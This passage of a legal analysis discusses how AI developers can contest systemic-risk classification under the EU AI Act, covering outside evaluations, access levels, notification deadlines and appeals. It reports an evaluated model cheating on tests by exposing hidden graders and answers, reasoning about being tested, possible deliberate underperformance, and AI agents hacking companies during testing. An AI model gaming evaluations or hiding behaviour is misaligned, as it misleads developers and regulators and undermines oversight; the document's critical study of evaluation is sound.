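No official in these statements treated the small number of users as a reason to leave Mythos unclassified, but no one announced a classification either. As of 12 May, the Commission had not yet used its power to designate the model (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

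Regnier's remark of 17 April described a commitment under a voluntary code. The remark seems to extend European supervision to models that nobody in the EU can use, but it doesn't follow that the Act itself applies to a model that its developer has not placed on the EU market.

Anthropic's own description of Mythos would make a rebuttal difficult. According to Mondaq, Anthropic calls Mythos a general-purpose frontier model and its most capable system for coding and agentic tasks. The company's reasons for restricting access also imply that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees "little doubt" that Mythos would be a model with systemic risk.

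In June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to another 150 companies in 15 countries, provided that they met its security requirements, and it expected to offer models of this class to all customers within weeks, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The number of organisations with access had risen from about 50 to about 200 in roughly two months. If Anthropic supplied the model to even one of them for use in the EU, it very probably placed Mythos on the EU market, however strict the vetting was.

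European authorities had to wait longer for access. On 1 July, after a US export ban, the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency had been offered access but had not yet received it (MLex, 2026). By 10 September, the EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

The Commission seems to want a say in controlled access. According to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Sioli has described an EU cybersecurity plan as a blueprint for organising access to models and for dealing with providers over the choice of "trusted users". If the Commission does want that say, it is unlikely to accept a provider's own list of trusted users as a reason to stop supervising the model.

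### A frontier model for 40 hospitals

Suppose a developer has a model that matches the best in the world and sells it only to 40 hospitals in the EU. The developer checks each hospital's security, and the contract allows only clinical and administrative work. The model is on the EU market from the first sale. It is still general-purpose, because the contract doesn't change what it can do. The developer concedes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

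The model's reach depends on whom the Commission counts. Forty hospitals are 40 business users, far below 10,000. If 3,000 employees use the model at each hospital, it has 120,000 direct users. If each hospital also offers 50,000 patients a chatbot based on the model, that adds two million users, about the level at which Röttger and colleagues would start to treat reach as relevant. The developer's API records might still show only 40 accounts.

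Switching off the public chatbot and restricting the model to vetted hospitals does reduce exposure. If one user in 100,000 wanted help with a serious crime, a public service with 100 million users would have 1,000 such people, while hospitals with about 100,000 users would have about one. A fair assessment of the model's risk should take this reduction into account. But one person may be enough to cause serious harm, and criminals can also steal an employee's password, so the developer would have to monitor use as well as vet the hospitals.

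Theft of the weights is a greater problem, because a thief can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions. Röttger and colleagues connect the protection of weights mainly with risks from capability, and a small number of users does little to reduce those. On-premises use can even make theft more likely. Suppose that each location holding a copy has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 40 copies, the chance of at least one theft is:

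$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

If the hospitals used an API and the weights stayed at one location, the chance of theft would be 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how letting hospitals run the model themselves to protect patients' data may expose the model. An API is safer for the model, but it requires the developer to handle sensitive medical requests. An exemption would also end the developer's duty under Article 55 to protect the model against theft, which is hard to justify when the developer's whole argument depends on limiting who has the model.

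Vetting customers also does not prevent harm during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies while being tested in 2026, and the AI Office is reportedly investigating both developers.

The hospitals' shared reliance on the model creates another kind of risk. If the model regularly overlooked a dangerous combination of drugs, all 40 might make the same mistake and harm patients who had never used the model. This would be serious, but perhaps not a systemic risk as the Act defines it, since a much weaker model could make the same error. It still shows that having few customers is poor evidence that a model's effects are small.

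The developer may also want more customers later. It could promise to notify the Commission before adding a forty-first hospital, but Mythos shows how quickly a provider's plans can change. The Commission would have to keep checking the customer list, the contracts and the security of each site. The AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Checking a claim about capability also takes work, but the result doesn't become outdated when the developer adds a customer.

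The developer's rebuttal would therefore very probably fail. Its restrictions would be far more useful as part of its risk mitigation once the Commission has confirmed the classification.

### Where a small user base helps

Low reach is more useful to the provider of the example model, which is well behind the leading models. The provider mainly argues that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission could accept that and still designate the model because of its impact on the market. If only 300 European companies use the model, the provider can show that designation on that ground is unlikely to be justified.

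User numbers also provide evidence about risks that capability tests don't cover well. For example, a model with 20,000 monthly users is unlikely to distort public debate. If the number is low simply because few people want the model, the provider has a good answer to the objection about mitigations, since it has imposed no restriction that it could later lift. The provider should report business users and end users separately, include people who use the model through other companies' products, and give a forecast for the coming year.

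A provider that publishes its model's weights can hardly argue that deployment is controlled and reach is limited. Other companies can host the model without reporting their user numbers to the provider, and download counts don't show how many people use it.

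## Using outside evaluators to support the case

An outside evaluator can make a provider's claim more credible, but the claim must still support an argument that the Commission accepts. The Commission accepts the argument that a model is well behind the leading models even with its filters switched off, so a provider can strengthen its case if an independent laboratory tests the model this way and confirms it. A finding that the filters almost never fail would support an argument that the Commission rejects.

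Article 52 does not require an outside report, but a provider has a conflict of interest when it tests its own model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that organisational bias and commercial priorities often constrain internal reviews, and that outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest and bring other methods. The conflict is especially strong in a rebuttal, because low scores help the provider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, considers outside assessments a complement to internal ones, not a replacement, because a developer's staff know the model best. A provider should therefore submit both sets of results and explain any differences.

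### Matching the test to the claim

Many outside tests measure how a model behaves, which is of limited use when the dispute is about what it can do. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, describes AILuminate, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. The tests measure how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour in 12 categories, and some of the prompts are kept secret to prevent gaming. A model can score well because it knows nothing dangerous or because its developer trained it to refuse, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Some tests with "safety" in their name do measure offensive cyber skills, so the provider has to check what each test measures.

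Vanschoren would let safety benchmarks inform the classification, because a model that is less capable overall than the leading models may still help with a cyberattack. The Commission does not take this position. If it did, the provider of a less capable model would need outside evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, signatories must have outsiders test their systemic-risk models in addition to testing the models themselves. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to an accepted reference model, or safer. They can also go ahead without outsiders if an early search finds nobody qualified, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The Code sets these conditions for the evaluator and the evaluation:

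- **Independence.** The evaluator does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the provider's control.
- **Expertise.** It knows the risk in question well and has experience in testing models.
- **Security.** It protects the information it receives and agrees to keep commercial secrets.
- **Access.** Where appropriate, it can examine the model's internal workings and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering), and test the version with the fewest safeguards.
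- **Information.** It receives relevant details of the training data, the model's standing instructions and earlier test results.
- **Time.** For most risks, 20 business days is appropriate.
- **Resources.** It has enough computing power and staff, including engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores artificially.
- **Confidential tests.** The provider may not store or analyse the test questions and answers without the evaluator's permission.

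The Code sets these conditions for a provider's risk assessment, not for rebuttal evidence, but they are the best available guide to what the Commission would find credible. A provider can probably pay for the evaluation, because the definition of independence rules out dependence on the provider but does not mention fees. If the provider does pay, the fee should not depend on the findings, and the evaluator should not earn most of its income from that provider.

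The recommended twenty business days is four weeks, twice as long as a provider has to notify the Commission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the provider must do so within two weeks of reaching the threshold or being able to reasonably foresee reaching it. A provider that wants an outside report in its first submission therefore has to hire the evaluator well in advance. If the model doesn't exist yet, the evaluator can only check the forecast, for example by repeating the tests on the smaller models it is based on.

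A small developer may also struggle to find an outside evaluator. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and urged the Commission to create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The Future of Life Institute adds that the AI Office may coordinate efforts to develop consistent standards, because the field is still immature.

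### How much access is enough

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means for a particular test. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, which they think correspond to three standards in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
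|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator sees everything and can train the model further | Comprehensive | Very large jumps, or decisions that depend on the results | More innovative |

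The right access level depends more on the claim being tested than on how much risk the provider thinks its model poses. A provider can't justify AL1 by assuming that the risk is low, because the evaluation is supposed to establish that. An evaluator can probably confirm that a model is 14 months behind on general benchmarks with black-box access to a version that doesn't refuse. But it needs AL3 to confirm that a model never learned virology, because it has to train the model further.

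Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions can address most of these risks, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let an evaluator work with a model's internals without holding a copy. They also mention AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, which sets "minimum operating conditions" and requires enough technical access to test the property in question. A provider could write AEF-1 into the evaluator's contract, but would still have to define the access itself, because the standard does not specify which kind is needed in which circumstances.

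Evaluations have often been much shorter than the Code recommends. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. That is under a quarter of the recommended time. A week may be enough to discover a dangerous ability, but it leaves little time to design new tests, fix faulty ones and run them again, so such a short evaluation would be weak evidence that an ability is absent.

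### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR had API access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw chain of thought. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts to cheat.

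| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. A provider could use the lowest figure to present the model as somewhat behind the leader, and an official could use the highest to place it far ahead.

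Counting cheating as failure makes sense for testing whether a model can do the assigned work. It is less suitable in a rebuttal, because breaking into a hidden test suite is a skill relevant to cyber offence. An outside report should therefore give the results under each scoring rule and describe what the model did when it cheated.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable way to judge whether a release brings a new kind of danger, but it would not help a rebuttal, because a model level with the state of the art matches the most advanced models and so meets the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

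The evaluation also covered only part of what a rebuttal has to address. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and places it below that level only in AI self-improvement. An outside finding about automated research provides no evidence about the other two fields.

METR is unusually open about the limits of its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. The understanding was that they would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The Code's rules on outside evaluators don't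 solve this problem, because they require confidentiality and include no right to publish.

For a rebuttal, giving the Commission all the evaluation results matters more than publishing them. The contract should let the evaluator send its full report, including unfavorable results, directly to the AI Office. It should also require the provider to disclose every evaluator it hired. Otherwise, the provider could commission five reports and submit only the one with the lowest scores.

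### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the UK institute's simulated network attack, and a single success was enough to show that it had the ability. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, but it may also have had too few attempts, poor tools or a reason to underperform.

Chance alone leaves a lot of room. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

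$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 14\%$$

At that rate, an attacker who tries ten times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the limit applies only under the test conditions, and an attacker with better tools or more patience might do better. The Code therefore calls for evaluators to use at least as much skill in drawing out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would.

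A report that supports a negative claim would need at least the following:

- **A narrow conclusion.** "This version, with these tools, scores below these five models on these tests" is something an evaluator can establish. "This model is safe" is not.
- **A comparison that shows the test works.** The evaluator should run a leading model under the same conditions. If the leader fails too, the task may simply be too hard or broken.
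- **The strongest version of the model.** This means no refusals or filters, the tools that customers will use, and further training if the claim is that knowledge is missing.
- **The number of attempts, with an upper limit on the success rate.** A score of zero means little without them.
- **A reading of the transcripts.** Someone has to check whether failures came from inability, refusals, software faults or deliberate underperformance.
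- **A list of what the evaluator could not do.** This includes anything the provider withheld or removed.

Transcripts also have limits. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about being tested. METR took some comfort from how visible the model's misbehaviour was, because OpenAI had evidently been able to catch it. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, since that model might have learned to hide them. Ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, including its records of how the model behaves in everyday use, and a test shortly before release doesn't provide that access.

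### Who can check the evidence for the EU

On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced its own scientific panel of 60 outside experts, most of them from academia, who serve two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office on classifying models and on methods for evaluating them, and its alerts can lead to a designation. Article 52(3) does not require the Commission to consult the panel about a rebuttal, though a difficult technical case would be a natural reason to do so.

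The members listed by the European Commission include Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's proposals for measuring high-impact capabilities and generality. A provider that bases its case on either method may therefore have a reader who knows that method's weaknesses.

The European Commission set the panel's rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, so three people may do most of the work on an opinion. A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. Members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, so a provider should not try to hire a member as its evaluator.

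The Commission can also test a model itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows its AI Office to do so after consulting the board of member states' representatives. The office may test a model to check a provider's compliance with the Act when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model with systemic risk. Neither ground mentions checking a rebuttal, but the second arguably covers a pending case because, according to the Future of Life Institute, the systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. After a successful rebuttal, only the compliance ground would remain.

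An Article 92 evaluation can go much deeper than METR's. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the European Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. It can also make the provider switch off logging so the provider can't see what the testers are doing.

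The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, including members of the scientific panel. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that a provider hires for its rebuttal may therefore be unavailable to the Commission for the same model. If few organisations can do the tests, the provider should ask the AI Office early which of them the Office hopes to use.

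A provider confident in its results could also offer the AI Office this level of access along with its arguments. Officials could then repeat the decisive tests, which would partly make up for the lack of an investigation stage.

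## Filing the arguments, the decision and what follows

A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and it has to file its arguments with the notification. It will therefore often have to argue about a model it has not yet trained.

### Estimating compute and notifying the Commission

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks".

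If the estimate is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider still has to monitor its compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. Suppose a company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and decides a few months after release to use another 0.2 × 10^25 on further training. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that this will take the model over the threshold.

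The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations. Rounding can mislead near the threshold. The example model's 1.08 × 10^25 becomes 1.1 × 10^25, which makes an 8% excess look like 10%, and a model at 1.04 × 10^25 would round to 1.0 × 10^25 and appear not to exceed the threshold. The provider should add the unrounded figure, since the Commission considers the size of the excess.

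The European Commission notes that the delay until August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 may also cover a version released today, if it comes from the same pre-training run as an older one. Providers of these older models will presumably have to notify by then, and some should have good capability arguments. For example, Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old by that date, and in November 2026 it was already about 45 points behind the leader on Epoch's index.

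### Arguing before the model exists

Here is a possible timetable for the example model, which needs 25 days of training on 10,000 chips.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provider finishes its compute plan and knows that the model will exceed the threshold |
| 15 March | It notifies the Commission and files its arguments, and training starts |
| 7 April | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
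| 9 April | Training ends |
| Late June | The final benchmark results and an outside evaluator's report are ready |

On 15 March the provider has only forecasts. It can't wait for the June results, because it would then be three months late and the Commission could fine it.

The European Commission says in its online FAQ that it may consider new information that a provider submits after the notification. In its decision, it may also allow for uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. The provider can therefore file its forecasts in March, state when the test results are due, and send the results in June.

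The Commission "may" consider later information but does not promise to, and it refers to information, not to arguments that the provider never made. Under Article 52(2), the provider presents its arguments with the notification. A provider that notifies without any arguments might have good evidence in June but no pending case to add it to, so even a short argument based on forecasts is much safer than none.

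If the provider files early and the Commission accepts its arguments before the systemic-risk duties apply, those duties might never begin. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, which the Commission presumes when compute passes the threshold, on 7 April in the example. The provider can't plan on early acceptance, and it shouldn't put off its risk assessment until 7 April either, because the assessment also has to cover the pre-training run.

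### How the Commission decides

The Commission assesses the arguments and gives reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Before rejecting them, it sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond to the draft and has a right of access to its file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets. The Commission bases these rights on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration.

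The draft decision is probably the provider's last real chance to repair its case. If the Commission doubts the benchmark results because the tests allowed too few tokens, for example, the provider can rerun the tests with more tokens and submit the new results. It should do so at this stage, because ByteDance could not rely on a helpful comparison that it first produced in court.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, whereas the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a gatekeeper after it receives complete information. Article 41 of the Charter requires the Commission to act within a reasonable time, but it is not yet clear how many months would be unreasonable for a technical dispute of this kind. If the Commission fails to act, the provider can formally call on it to do so and, if it takes no position within two months, go to court.

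The Commission adopted procedural rules for general-purpose models in July 2026, effective 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover only the Commission's own evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to a fine, so they do not apply when a provider contests its classification. In fine proceedings, a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. A provider contesting its classification has no guaranteed minimum time to respond, though it could cite the 21 days as a fair standard if the Commission gave it only a week.

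Under Article 12 of the regulation, time limits "under" the AI Act start on the working day after the event. If that includes the notification deadline, a provider that finishes its estimate on a Friday has two weeks from the Monday. The regulation's limited scope makes this uncertain, so a careful provider would not rely on the extra weekend. It would also follow the rules on digital filing, which require a qualified electronic signature. Under those rules, a document that the Commission can't open does not count as received.

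A second draft regulation does not help either, because it concerns AI systems rather than the classification of models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows.

### When the duties start and end

| Event | Effect on the systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|
| The provider files arguments | None. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case |
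| The Commission rejects the arguments | The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | The duties end when the Commission informs the provider |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider should have notified | The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | The duties apply from the moment the Commission informs the provider |

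If a provider stops its systemic-risk work on the day it files its arguments and the Commission rejects them six months later, the provider will have been in breach for those six months.

Even if the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider may still risk a fine for not complying earlier, because the Commission says acceptance ends the duties only from the day the provider learns of it. The provider could object that a model without high-impact capabilities never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), so the duties never applied. That reading is reasonable, and the Commission might not want to fine a provider over a model it had just exempted, but complying while waiting for the decision is still safer.

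An acceptance is also conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and this duty begins as soon as the provider learns that the change is coming. It must also do so if the decision turns out to rest on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Guidelines do not define a substantial change. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by proposing a measurable trigger in its filing. For the example model, this might be a gain of more than five points on Epoch's index, or a cybersecurity score within five points of the leading model's. The Commission doesn't have to adopt the proposal, but its willingness to set conditions for reassessment suggests it might. Better models from competitors shouldn't require a new notification, because they strengthen the case for the exemption.

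### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can still designate a model after a successful rebuttal. Article 52(4) allows it to designate any general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from its scientific panel. The example model might be exempted on capability grounds in 2027, then designated in 2028 because thousands of European businesses had started to use it.

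The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider fails to notify the Commission, and the provider may then be fined, up to the same limits as for any other breach by a model provider. Concealment is risky because employees and customers can report a provider. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models.

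The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts only when the breach ends. Failure to notify seems likely to be a continuing breach, so the five years would not start until the provider notifies. A request for information restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. Its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission designates a model on 1 February, the provider can apply from 1 August. At the recent pace of progress, the leading models will have gained about seven index points by then. These newer models count as a new reason, but benchmark results that the provider already had in January do not.

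The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months before asking again. The Act does not specify how long the provider must wait if the Commission declines to reassess.

### A notified model that later falls behind

The right to request reassessment covers only models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). This excludes models that providers notified because of their compute, whether the Commission rejected the provider's arguments against classification or the provider made none.

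Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission designates it because it is unusually capable. Another company trains an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and notifies the Commission on time. Two years later, both models are far behind the most capable models. Oddly, only the first company has an express right to request reassessment.

The gap matters most for models that once led the field. The Commission compares a model with the leaders "at the time of notification", which has passed for a model that led in August 2025. Its provider would have a good capability argument if the Commission made the comparison now, because the model was far behind by November 2026.

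The provider still has some options:

- **A condition in the decision.** When the Commission rejects the arguments, it can set out what would justify another look. The provider should ask for this in its original filing.
- **A higher threshold.** The Commission can raise the compute threshold by delegated act. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption for both the example model and Llama 3.1 405B. But the timing is up to the Commission.
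- **A request outside Article 52(5).** The provider can ask the Commission to recognise that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities.

The third option has reasonable legal support. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that *has* high-impact capabilities, and the Commission accepts that the required level rises over time. A model can therefore stop meeting the condition without changing. The Commission could answer that the presumption still applies because the model's compute has not fallen, and that the Act allows providers to argue against the presumption only with their notification.

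The provider seems to have the better case. A rebuttable presumption should not become permanent just because a deadline passed before the decisive facts existed, and Article 52(5) shows that the legislators expected models to lose their classification over time. They may have overlooked notified models. Until the Commission or a court agrees, the provider has to keep complying.

### Going to court

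The provider can challenge a rejection before the General Court, normally within two months, and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Guidelines attribute legal effects to the decision, so the Commission would find it hard to argue that the decision can't be reviewed. Because the Guidelines aren't binding, a provider that objects to paragraph 40, on mitigations, would probably have to wait for a decision that applies the paragraph and challenge that decision.

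Going to court does not automatically suspend the provider's duties. The provider can ask for interim relief, but it would have to show urgency, and the cost of complying is unlikely to establish that for a large developer.

Litigation is also slow compared with AI progress. ByteDance was still waiting for a final judgment more than three years after its designation. At the recent rate, the leading models would gain more than 40 index points in three years, and by then the provider may have stopped selling the model at issue. A court case therefore makes more sense for a provider that wants to settle a legal question, such as the status of safeguards, for its future models than for one that wants relief for a single model.

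### No public decisions so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. No official list appears to be public, and the Commission's page on Article 52 links only to the Guidelines. No rebuttal or decision on one appears to be public either.

The Commission has also withheld information in related matters. It has not named the developers that received its first safety requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In September 2026 it would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), from the German news site heise.

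CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are insufficient. A provider may have raised a rebuttal in such a discussion and dropped it after a discouraging answer, so the silence doesn't mean that no provider has tried.

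Without decisions to consult, providers have no precedents on how far behind a model must be or which tests the Commission trusts. A published list would help somewhat, even without the decisions. If a well-known model with an estimated 3 × 10^25 FLOP were missing from the list, its provider might have rebutted the presumption, but the model might also be in the transitional period until August 2027 or not on the EU market.

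### A checklist for the filing

A filing should contain:

1. **The compute estimate**, rounded and unrounded, with the method, the assumptions and the date on which the provider knew that the model would meet the threshold.
2. **Each argument separately**, so that the capability argument can succeed even if the risk argument fails.
3. **The evidence available now**, including the leading models used for comparison and the date of their results.
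4. **A timetable for later evidence**, with forecast ranges that the Commission can check against the final results.
5. **Proposed conditions** for a new notification after acceptance and for another look after rejection.
6. **A confidential and a non-confidential version**, with the trade secrets marked.
7. **A plan for meeting the systemic-risk duties** while the Commission considers the case.

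With no public decisions to study, the likeliest causes of failure have to come from the Guidelines and the gatekeeper cases:

- **The provider waits for perfect evidence.** It notifies after the tests and begins its case by explaining a breach.
- **It relies on safeguards.** Asked whether safety measures can support an exemption, the European Commission answers "Generally, no".
- **It makes claims that fit almost every model above the threshold**, the mistake ByteDance made about social networks.
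- **It proves too little.** Good average results leave open whether the model has one dangerous skill.
- **It keeps evidence back for court**, where the judges may refuse to consider it.
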